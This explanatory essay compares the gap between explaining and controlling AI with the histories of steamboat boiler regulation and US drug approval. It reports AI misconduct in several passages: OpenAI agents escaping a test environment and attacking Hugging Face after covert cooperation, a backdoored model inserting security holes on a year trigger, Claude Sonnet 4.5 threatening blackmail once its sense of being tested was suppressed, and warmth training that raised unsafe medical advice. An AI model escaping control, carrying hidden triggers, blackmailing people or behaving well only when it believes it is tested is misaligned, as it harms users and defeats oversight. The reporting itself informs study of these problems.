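# Public expectations of governments when developers cannot fully explain a technology

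## What people ask to have explained, and what developers can explain

When a technology can hurt people, the public tends to expect the government to find out why it behaves as it does and to keep it under control. Researchers have traced these expectations through steam boilers, medicines, nuclear power, food scares and, more recently, computer systems that make decisions about people. The first expectation is unusually hard to meet for artificial intelligence, because even the companies that build the largest AI models cannot fully explain them. A government can also meet one expectation without the other, since it may control a technology that nobody can explain or fail to control one that is well understood.

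Suppose a man with a bad back asks a chatbot how many paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets he can take in a day, and the chatbot gives a number high enough to damage his liver. He takes that many and ends up in hospital. The people around him want an explanation, which might mean any of four different things.

### Four requests

Suppose his daughter wants to know how the model turned a question about tablets into that number. She is asking for a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of the internal process that produces a system's behaviour. For a leading commercial model, hardly anyone outside the developer can attempt one, since this requires reading and altering the model's internal activity. The developer could attempt one, but would be able to explain only part of the process.

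His doctor may not care how the chatbot works inside, only how often it gets doses wrong. That question calls for *performance evidence*, meaning results of tests or trials that show how well and how safely something works, whether or not anyone knows why. (Regulators have approved medicines on this basis without knowing how they work.) Developers and outside testers can both supply this evidence for chatbots, and they supply a lot. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, describes an "evaluation gap": a model's scores before release do not reliably predict what it does afterwards. In one study it cites, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses when researchers looked at more than 300,000 real interactions. In another, researchers gave models extra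 training to make them sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The doctor could therefore learn rather little from a good benchmark score about how safely the chatbot would advise the next patient.

The hospital's safety officer wants something narrower, an *incident explanation*, which is a finding of what caused one particular failure. For example, the company may have released a new version that week, or the chatbot may have retrieved a bad web page. Outsiders have to ask the developer, which holds the logs and can rerun the conversation with one thing changed at a time. Members of the US Congress did ask in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) from OpenAI got out of an internal test environment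 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the members wanted urgent action to understand what had happened and prevent a repeat. An incident explanation need not cover every underlying mechanism. Most people would be satisfied with "it copied a bad web page", much as a crash investigator who could not derive the airflow is satisfied with "ice on the wings".

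*Reasons for a decision* are the grounds given to a person for a decision about them. The paracetamol case may not involve such a decision, since the chatbot only answered a question. But if the man's insurer then used an AI system to refuse to pay his hospital bill, the insurer would owe him reasons, and in some fields the law already requires them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of mortgage assessments in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He says the legal requirement to give reasons keeps opaque models from being used there.

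### Opacity, accountability and trust

*Opacity* means that people affected by a system, or its makers, cannot tell why it behaves as it does. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell separated three sources of it: secrecy, lack of expertise and the system itself. The man's family would face all three. Companies disclose little about their training data or internal safety tests, sometimes for reasonable purposes such as security. Even if the company published everything, the family could not understand it, and a specialist they hired would find billions of numbers with nothing to show what they mean. A legislature can order a company to open its files and can pay for experts, but it cannot get an explanation from anyone if none exists.

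The company must still account for its conduct. The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defined *accountability* in 2007 as a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question, judge and impose consequences. Managers can explain why the company let its chatbot answer dosing questions, what it tested and what it knew about earlier errors, all without knowing what goes on inside the network. Opacity does make it harder to prove causation. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

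The man in the example could not check the dose himself, so he relied on the company and on whoever supervises it. This is *social trust*, the willingness to rely on the institutions that manage a hazard one cannot judge or control oneself. *Trustworthiness* is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify trust, whether or not people give it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill emphasized this distinction in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, arguing that the sensible aim is well-placed trust, not more trust for its own sake. Training the chatbots to have a warm manner presumably led people to trust them more, but it also made the models less trustworthy.

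### Control without explanation, and the reverse

Developers can stop a model from picking up dangerous knowledge about biological threats by filtering it out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that this works, and developers can do it without knowing how the model would have stored the knowledge. The chatbot's maker could likewise block dosing questions immediately and send people to a pharmacist. Some users would get around the block by rephrasing their questions, but the maker would have reduced the danger without learning its cause.

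Developers can know why a model misbehaves and still fail to correct it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. The experimenters knew exactly why the model misbehaved, because they had trained it to, yet the behaviour survived standard safety training. One method, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the fault, often made the fault harder to spot. In follow-up work, researchers built a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the hidden behaviour is about to start. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

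The cause of the behaviour was known and a detector could identify it almost perfectly, but the standard methods still did not correct it. A detector does give an operator some control, since they can shut the model off when it detects the behaviour, but only if they know which behaviour to build a detector for.

### What companies and governments have admitted

Amodei writes in the essay that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. Amodei later makes the narrower claim that when a model summarises a document, its developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it picks one word over another. They do know a good deal at other levels, because they choose the architecture (the general design of the network), the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Amodei compares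 this to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener decides roughly where the plant goes but cannot predict its exact shape.

Amodei also calls the situation "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is more debatable. The essay's footnote lists economies and human brain development among the things people understand in principle but not in detail, although neither is a product that a company sells.

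Three months later the US government acknowledged the same gap in an official document. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), describes the inner workings of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as "poorly understood". According to the plan, technologists know how language models work at a high level but "often cannot explain why a model produced a ...", which makes any particular system hard to predict. "Often" is milder than Amodei's "no idea". The heading over the passage calls for investment in interpretability (research into how models work inside), control and robustness, so the plan lists explaining and controlling as separate tasks.

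Bengio and colleagues used nearly the same words in February 2026, writing that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". Their report is weaker as an admission by governments but stronger as a finding, because its writers had full discretion over the content and the national nominees gave only technical feedback. Its evidence stops in December 2025, but nothing since has reversed the finding. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues, a group that includes a researcher at Anthropic, wrote of neural networks that we do not "understand how they work or reliably control what they do", which concedes that both parts of the public's expectation, understanding and control, are unmet.

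### What researchers can trace in late 2026

A language model is a very large network of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections whose strengths training adjusts. Its developer can look up every one of those strengths but lacks a translation of them into terms people understand. Single neurons are a poor guide because most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas; the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers partly solved this problem with sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of neurons that match cleaner concepts, or "features". Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

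Features link together to form circuits. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to activate "Austin". As of April 2025, researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, published in July 2026, describes a way to identify words that are active inside a model even though they appear nowhere in the text. For every word in the vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then see which of these patterns are active. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" is active before the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced it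 with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6, which shows that the pattern drives the answer and does not just accompany it.

One of Anthropic's examples is close to the paracetamol case. A user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger, and patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" are active while the model is still reading the message. With such a tool, the maker of the family's chatbot could check whether any warning pattern was active before the chatbot gave the bad answer, and could give the daughter some real information.

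She might also get nothing, because these readable patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic found that much routine work, including the recall of simple facts, does not pass through them. A maximum daily dose is a simple fact, so the model may have recalled it without using them. The family can't solve this by asking the chatbot why it gave its answer, because Claude's reports about itself track the readable patterns and are less reliable about the rest.

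The same tool also complicates the doctor's request. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive and never did. But patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the scenario, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of that kind, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. A clean test record may therefore be partly due to the fact that the model internally represented the scenario as a test. Performance evidence can be useful without an explanation of the mechanism, but in this case examining the mechanism changed how far the evidence could be relied on.

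*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the autumn of 2026, breaks a network into components and draws graphs of how strongly each one influences those after it. The graphs don't give the rule by which one component affects another, so nobody can compute the model's output from them. The researchers call their explanations of the model's behaviour incomplete.

Researchers disagree about how far they are from understanding neural networks. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word post in October that the networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Cammarata re-examined a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats, seemingly without reason, and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. Explaining one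 neuron in an old image model is still far from explaining a chatbot's answer about tablets. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood by anyone. The field has no agreed way to measure such a percentage, so the figure is best read as an expert's rough sense of scale.

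Barez and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. First, explanations that look finished get revised. One team published an account in 2023 of how neural networks learn a task from abstract algebra, a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were. Second, the methods scale badly. Training one of the main circuit-tracing tools on a model with nine billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues call the job intractable for frontier models. They advise researchers to report what they searched, for instance that they found no circuit for deception among the top-scoring tenth of components, and never to report that no such circuit exists. They also call the belief that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

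Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December). One of several reasons is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Another is that Claude and other systems have done unwanted things to real people and computer systems, and somebody has to work out why. Lindsey describes a growing need for "forensic investigation" and for public accounts of causes that people can follow. The safety officer and Congress asked for the same thing, but for now the company that built the model is also the one investigating it.

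## Steam boilers: research and regulation, 1816 to 1860

Steamboat owners in the early nineteenth century could not explain why their boilers exploded, and in 1830 the US government paid an outside body to find out. That body had much of the answer by 1836, but Congress did not pass a law that clearly reduced explosions until 1852. Scholars disagree about how much the research contributed.

Most of the explosions happened on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries). A boat there might carry a row of up to seven boilers. Each was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long, with a furnace at one end and two flues that carried hot gas through the water. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a thesis on steamboat safety devices, estimates that one boiler at high pressure could release as much energy as about 300 pounds of dynamite.

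### From the Washington to the Helen McGregor

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came on 9 June 1816 near Marietta, Ohio, when the end of a boiler on the *Washington* blew off and scalding water hit the crew. The following year, Philadelphia's city council set up a panel on the problem. The panel could not say why boilers exploded, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, but it still recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and pass a strength test like the one for gun barrels. The state legislature ignored the recommendations.

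In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people in full view of the press. Members of the House of Representatives proposed an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but they had little time left in the session and almost no information about how boilers worked, and the proposal failed. A ban might not have addressed the problem, since low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones in the years before 1832 (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft paper in economic history).

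In 1824, the Supreme Court held in *Gibbons v. Ogden* that Congress had authority over commerce on navigable waters. Alabama and several other states later passed their own steamboat laws, but these had little effect because they applied only within each state's borders. Effective regulation had to come from Congress.

The *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis on 24 February 1830 and killed about 60 people. Congress responded by telling the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on the causes of such accidents and how to prevent them. Ingham sent one investigator to the Atlantic coast and another to the Mississippi valley. Owners and officers refused to help them and said explosions were none of the government's business.

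Meanwhile the Franklin Institute, a society that Philadelphia's mechanics and inventors had founded in 1824, had started its own inquiry. Its committee thought that regulation was overdue, but that nobody would enact it until someone understood why boilers exploded. It wanted the research done by a public body whose reputation would "place their motives beyond suspicion", and considered the Institute such a body. But it had no money for experiments and was preparing to send out questionnaires. In August Ingham read about the inquiry in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who would supervise the work, drew up a list and estimated the cost at about $1,500. Ingham agreed, and the federal government funded private research for the first time.

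### The Franklin Institute's experiments

One group of experimenters studied how steam forms and how boilers burst, testing theories that engineers and rivermen already held. They built a small glass boiler with brass ends, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, so that they could watch the water while they read its temperature and level. They also used a three-foot iron boiler set in a brick furnace, and they blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia.

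Some people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The experimenters showed that water did not split this way inside a boiler. Even if red-hot iron had split the water, the iron would have taken up the oxygen that the hydrogen needed to burn.

The experimenters injected water into steam much hotter than the boiling point at its pressure, and the pressure fell. The more water they injected, the further it fell, because turning water into steam takes a great deal of heat, and the water drew that heat from the steam already there. This contradicted one reputable engineer's explanation of boiler explosions. Steam can become this hot when a boiler runs low on water, and the engineer supposed that water pumped into it would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. This was a reasonable guess, since many boilers exploded just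 as the engine, which drove the pumps, restarted after a stop.

Western rivermen thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The experimenters disproved this by feeding steam gradually into a boiler until it exploded. A crew who watched only for sudden jumps would therefore miss a slow and equally deadly rise.

They also tested a safety device that French law already required, a piece of metal alloy that would melt at a set temperature and open a hole in the boiler or set off an alarm. The device had a hidden fault, because steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, and what remained no longer melted at the set temperature. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube, which let heat through but protected it from the pressure.

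A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure how iron, steel and copper lose strength at high temperatures. The boiler tests showed that repeated heating and cooling weakens metal with no water against it. Together, these results pointed to low water, rather than exploding gas, as a cause of boiler explosions. If the water fell too low, the furnace overheated the bare flues, and the weakened metal could give way at a pressure it would normally have held.

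That mechanism also explains why most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main engine, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fires going to save time. Engineers knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but according to Langlois and colleagues, they did not know why.

The work explained how boilers fail in general, but could not establish what had destroyed the *Helen McGregor*. The Institute sent the House its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress now had an explanation and a plan for control, but acted on neither. Daniel Webster quoted one member as saying that the government should "attend to its own business".

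### The Moselle and the Act of 1838

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838 at President Van Buren's urging, but the House did not act on it. On 25 April the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the Ohio, exploded just above Cincinnati. Nobody knows how many people died. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019), a thesis on the origins of the regulation, gives 81 deaths, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. Invention & Technology reports that more than 300 people were on board, of whom 117 survived. The House passed the bill after the explosion.

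The historian Louis Hunter wrote in 1949 that "the shock of individual disasters", often close to home, moved legislators more than total losses and relative risks did. (Psychologists later measured what makes some hazards alarm people more than their death tolls suggest.) The dates support Hunter, since the Institute's report had been before the House for two years when the *Moselle* blew up. White goes further and argues that regulation resulted solely from fear of sudden, random death, and that Americans had not changed their minds about government. "Solely" seems too strong, because the Senate had passed its bill three months before the disaster.

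The U.S. Congress's new law, approved on 7 July, was *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspector, who had to make "a thorough examination" and certify whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The Act did not define soundness or prescribe any test. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection, so an inspector who failed too many boilers could expect less business. Langlois and colleagues say that inspectors had no other income from the work.

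The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in March 1840 that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, taking the master's word that everything was in good condition. The law provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal.

Congress had also tried to deter negligence through civil liability and criminal penalties. In a lawsuit, an explosion would count as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In principle, this strengthened accountability by shifting the burden of explanation onto the people who ran the boat, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

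One clause, which required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped to keep the pressure down, may have made boats more dangerous. The Senate committee pointed out that if nobody was pumping in fresh water, letting out steam would only lower the water faster and uncover the flues. Congress had tried to control the pressure but overlooked the water level, although the Institute's findings gave good reason to worry about it.

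The committee had not fully absorbed those findings either. It described how passengers crowded to one side at a landing, tilting the boat so that water ran out of the higher boilers and their flues became red-hot. But it also thought that spray rising into the overheated steam instantly turned into more steam, an idea the Institute had disproved four years earlier.

### The Act of 1852

The committee recognized that an inspector could not judge a boiler by looking at it. Forcing rivets into badly aligned holes could leave hidden weaknesses, and of two iron plates that looked the same, one could be several times stronger than the other. It said the only practical test was to fill the boiler with water and raise the pressure above its working level, which is called a hydrostatic test. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler usually leaks or splits during the test rather than exploding.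 The test provides performance evidence, since it shows only whether the boiler withstands the pressure.

An Act passed by the U.S. Congress on 30 August 1852 required this test every year for boats that carried passengers. It set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. They then had to test each boiler at 1.5 times its permitted pressure, so a standard boiler had to withstand 165 pounds per square inch.

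Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which inspectors granted for one year and could revoke. Pumps had to supply enough water whether or not the boat was moving, which addressed the main danger at docks. Manufacturers had to stamp their iron with its quality and origin. Nine supervising inspectors, chosen for their knowledge of steam and paid $1,500 a year by the Treasury, oversaw the local boards. If a board refused to certify a boat, it had to give its reasons in writing, and the owner could appeal. Congress also dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which benefited owners.

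Many western owners had wanted the change, mainly so that the government would pay for inspections. Licensing may have suited them too, because it moved some of the cost of training and selecting engineers onto the government and the engineers.

### Measuring the effect of the laws

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke described an unregulated system that failed until public outcry and the efforts of scientifically knowledgeable people brought effective federal regulation. Langlois and colleagues doubted that the system had been failing, and tested that claim using figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They divided the number of explosions by person-miles, the total distance that passengers and crew travelled.

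The rate fell from 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.0056 in 1851, the last full year before the new law. Multiplying the rates by the paper's mileage gives 4 explosions in 1825 and 10 in 1851, while travel grew about 36-fold. A newspaper reader would have seen more disasters even as each mile of travel became much safer. The improvement was uneven. The worst year appears to be 1830, but the paper's mileage for that year repeats its figures for 1828, which may make 1830 look worse than it was.

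Langlois and colleagues also note that deaths per mile from steamboat boiler explosions were of the same order as those from car travel for much of the twentieth century. The full risk of steamboat travel was probably about twice as high, because explosions caused 886 of the 1,921 deaths in the Senate committee's figures for 272 steamboat accidents of all kinds.

To separate the effect of the laws from the general trend, the paper uses a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The model relates the logarithm of the explosion rate to the year, the average age of the fleet, how heavily loaded the boats were, and a variable for the 1852 Act, set at 0 until 1852 and at 1 from 1853. The coefficient on that variable is −1.049. Raising *e* to that power converts it from logarithms and shows that the explosion rate with the Act in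 force was about 35% of what the model would otherwise predict, a fall of 65%. The standard error is about 0.31, so the data are compatible with a fall of between about a third and about four-fifths.

The coefficient for deaths is −1.755, a fall of about 83%, but the model fits deaths much less well because one bad explosion can account for most of a year's deaths.

The timing supports the Act as the cause. When the researchers moved the break to 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect. Breaks in 1854 and 1856 were significant, but less so than the 1852 break.

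The paper also reports a Chow test, which checks whether separate sets of coefficients for the years before and after the Act fit the data significantly better than a single set for all the years. It prints a test statistic of 5.31, but its own figures give a lower number. The unexplained variation is 7.936 with one set of coefficients and 4.61 + 0.50 = 5.11 with two, so the statistic should be [(7.936 − 5.11) ÷ 4] ÷ [5.11 ÷ 28], or about 3.9. That still exceeds the critical value of 2.71, so the test still supports the conclusion that the relationship changed, although the later period contains only nine years.

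The researchers then projected the pre-1852 relationship forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act or other changes. The table gives their figures, converted to explosions per billion person-miles.

| Year | Expected without the Act | Actual | Actual below expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 9.50 | 2.18 | 77% |
| 1854 | 8.12 | 4.76 | 41% |
| 1855 | 7.50 | 2.89 | 61% |
| 1856 | 6.36 | 1.27 | 80% |
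| 1857 | 5.73 | 1.42 | 75% |
| 1858 | 5.58 | 1.80 | 68% |
| 1859 | 4.90 | 2.56 | 48% |
| 1860 | 3.73 | 2.16 | 42% |
| Sum of yearly rates | 51.42 | 19.04 | 63% |

The total shortfall of 63% is close to the regression's 65%, but the two calculations share most of their data, so they are not independent checks on each other. The projection implies about 130 explosions over the eight years, compared with an actual total of fewer than 50. The gap narrows towards 1860 because the expected rate keeps falling while the actual rate does not. If the projected trend had continued without the Act, boats would have reached the 1853 rate in the mid-1860s, which suggests that the Act made them safer about a decade sooner.

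Langlois and colleagues also tried a similar variable for the 1838 Act, but they do not print the result because, they say, it was never significant. The average explosion rate halved, from about 0.019 per million person-miles in 1831–38 to about 0.009 in 1839–51, but it was already falling, and the model can account for the drop without any effect from the law. A small effect could have gone undetected in so few years of data, but a large one would be surprising given how inspectors worked under the Act.

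### Research or regulation

Langlois and colleagues found a large effect for the 1852 Act, but they suggest that federal research on boilers, and the spread of its results, may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their evidence for this is much weaker, because no variable in their model measures research. The steady improvement appears as a time trend, which includes everything that got better gradually.

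Several other changes could each account for part of the trend, and most did not depend on the Institute. Craftsmen learned to machine parts more precisely and to design boilers that were quicker to clean. Shortly before 1852, many boats acquired "doctor pumps", which could feed water to the boilers while the boat stood at a dock. Ownership had also become more concentrated by 1860, which may have given owners more reason to supervise their crews.

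The research also reached few of the people who ran boilers. Apart from instalments in the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed. The House also printed it in 1836, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury transmitting a report*, but few boiler operators were likely to see a congressional document. In December 1848 the Commissioner of Patents completed a new study of explosions with long extracts from the Institute's report, and 10,000 copies came out in 1849. By then the explosion rate had been falling for more than twenty years. If the new study had caused a sharp improvement, the paper's test for a break at 1850 should have detected it, but the result was not significant. Knowledge could have spread slowly by word of mouth, but the paper has no measure of that either.

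Denault had written a dissertation on the same explosions the year before. According to Bernhardt, Denault attributed most of the improvement there to knowledge about the strength of boiler materials and found no demonstrable reduction from the inspection service. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect for 1852 in the paper Denault then co-wrote. Bernhardt also criticises Burke for relying on laws and official documents, which made the reform look more orderly than it was.

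Burke seems right that effective regulation saved many lives, but wrong that safety was not improving before it. The research probably helped too, though no regression on these data could isolate its effect. It gave Congress grounds for requiring a constant water supply and discredited theories that could have led to useless rules. If boilers had exploded because of gas that formed without warning, testing the strength of the iron would have done little good.

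Yet two of the most important controls in the 1852 Act, the hydrostatic strength test and the tamper-proof safety valve, closely resemble what the Philadelphia panel proposed in 1817 without knowing why boilers exploded. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the hydrostatic test, though their model cannot separate its effect from that of the rest of the Act.

The 1852 Act required alloys that would melt when a boiler got too hot. The Treasury promoted Cadwallader Evans's safety guard, a device that used such an alloy and owed much to the Institute's experiments. Hundreds of steamboats carried it by 1855. Bernhardt says it apparently did not work well, and the engineers who had to use it called it a "humbug" that interfered with their control of their machinery. They had got rid of it by the early 1860s.

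## Medicines: approval without a known mechanism, 1938 to 2026

A hydrostatic test showed whether a boiler would hold without explaining why boilers fail. US drug law now relies on the same kind of evidence. Since 1962, a company has had to prove by experiment that a new medicine works before selling it, but has never had to prove how it works. Some scholars think governments should judge AI systems the same way.

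### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the Act of 1938

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did no safety tests, which the law did not require. It sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981).

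The American Medical Association heard of deaths on 11 October, obtained samples and quickly identified the poison. The government found it harder to recover the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds for seizure. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went through sales slips and questioned salesmen, and with local officials' help they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

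A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years when the public outcry got it passed, much as the *Moselle* explosion had done for the steamboat bill a century earlier. Under the 1938 Act, companies had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history by one of the agency's historians. They did not have to show that the drug worked. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, overstates the Act by describing it as requiring approval before sale.

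### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The evidence companies submitted under the 1938 Act was often poor. William Goodrich, a former chief counsel of the FDA, recalled that a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one might write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

The FDA already knew that letters from grateful customers were poor evidence that a medicine worked. In the 1930s it had tried to stop the sale of Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made of milk sugar and a plant called horsetail. The maker produced letters from customers, but officials matched a sample with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court let the sales continue because the law then required proof that the maker intended to defraud people.

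From 1958 Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry, initially about high prices. Companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, which drew attention to how bad much of the research was. A former medical director at the drug company Squibb agreed that most research fails, but complained that companies "market so many of their failures".

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Europe, turned out to cause severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, doubted its safety and never approved it, but the company had already given samples to doctors. About 20,000 Americans took it, many without knowing it was experimental. Congress unanimously passed amendments in October 1962.

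Some of the amendments directly addressed what had gone wrong, for instance by requiring researchers to get patients' informed consent. The largest change was that companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. This had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Companies also could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not replied.

"Substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard in American law. A former FDA chief counsel placed it between "a scintilla and a preponderance". The law was demanding because it required this evidence to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Negotiators added this phrase in a late compromise, and Junod notes that the industry did not fully appreciate its significance.

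The FDA also had to reassess the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. Thirty expert panels reviewed them. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief". The agency eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations from the market.

The current statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires a drug application to include full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. It does not require an explanation of how the drug works.

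Thalidomide shows that regulators can manage a drug's risks without knowing how it causes harm. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which it damages embryos until 2010, after governments had kept it away from pregnant women for nearly half a century. In 1998, the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests and used contraception.

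### How a trial can show that a drug works

A sick person who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered anyway. The patient may also feel better because they expect to, or a hopeful doctor may record an improvement that did not happen. *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, says the purpose of a trial is to separate the drug's effect from these other influences.

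Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people with back pain join a trial of a new pill. A computer randomly assigns 100 to the pill and the other 100 to a dummy pill that looks the same. Neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who got which. Two weeks later, 60 people on the new pill and 40 on the dummy say their pain has at least halved.

A doctor who had given the pill to 100 patients, with no comparison group, would have seen 60 improve and might have credited the pill with all 60. Judging by the dummy group, about 40 would probably have improved without it. Natural recovery, expectation and generous scoring should affect both groups about equally, so the difference of 20 in 100 comes either from the pill or from chance in how the computer assigned patients to the groups.

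Statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a difference. If the pill did nothing, the same 100 people would have improved whichever group they were in. The typical chance difference between the groups, called the standard error, would be √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)], or about 0.07. The observed difference of 0.20 is about 2.8 times as large, and chance would produce a gap at least that big in fewer than one trial in 100. The pill therefore probably works, but the size of its benefit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 extra people helped per 100.

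This calculation does not depend on what the pill does inside the body, so the result would be just as strong if the pill worked in a way nobody had thought of.

Trials like this became standard only after the Second World War. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had too little streptomycin, a new antibiotic, to treat every tuberculosis patient, which justified choosing at random who got it. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. But the bacteria often became resistant, and more than half of the treated patients died within five years, so Junod overstates the result when she writes that Hill showed the drug could cure tuberculosis.

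Trials can also miss rare harms. If the invented pill caused liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no cases in a trial that gave it to 100 people. Regulators therefore ask for larger trials and keep collecting reports of harm after a drug goes on sale.

### Aspirin, anaesthesia and drug labels

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. His finding also helped explain why aspirin can damage the stomach, since prostaglandins protect its lining.

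Around 1980, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver in children. They found the link by comparing children who had the illness with similar children who did not, rather than through Vane's discovery of how aspirin works. The FDA required a warning on the label from 1986. Reported US cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987, although scientists still do not know exactly how aspirin contributes to the illness.

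Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since the 1840s. Researchers have identified many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on but still disagree about how these actions make a person unconscious. Anaesthetists manage the danger by monitoring the patient's breathing, oxygen and blood pressure and adjusting the dose throughout the operation.

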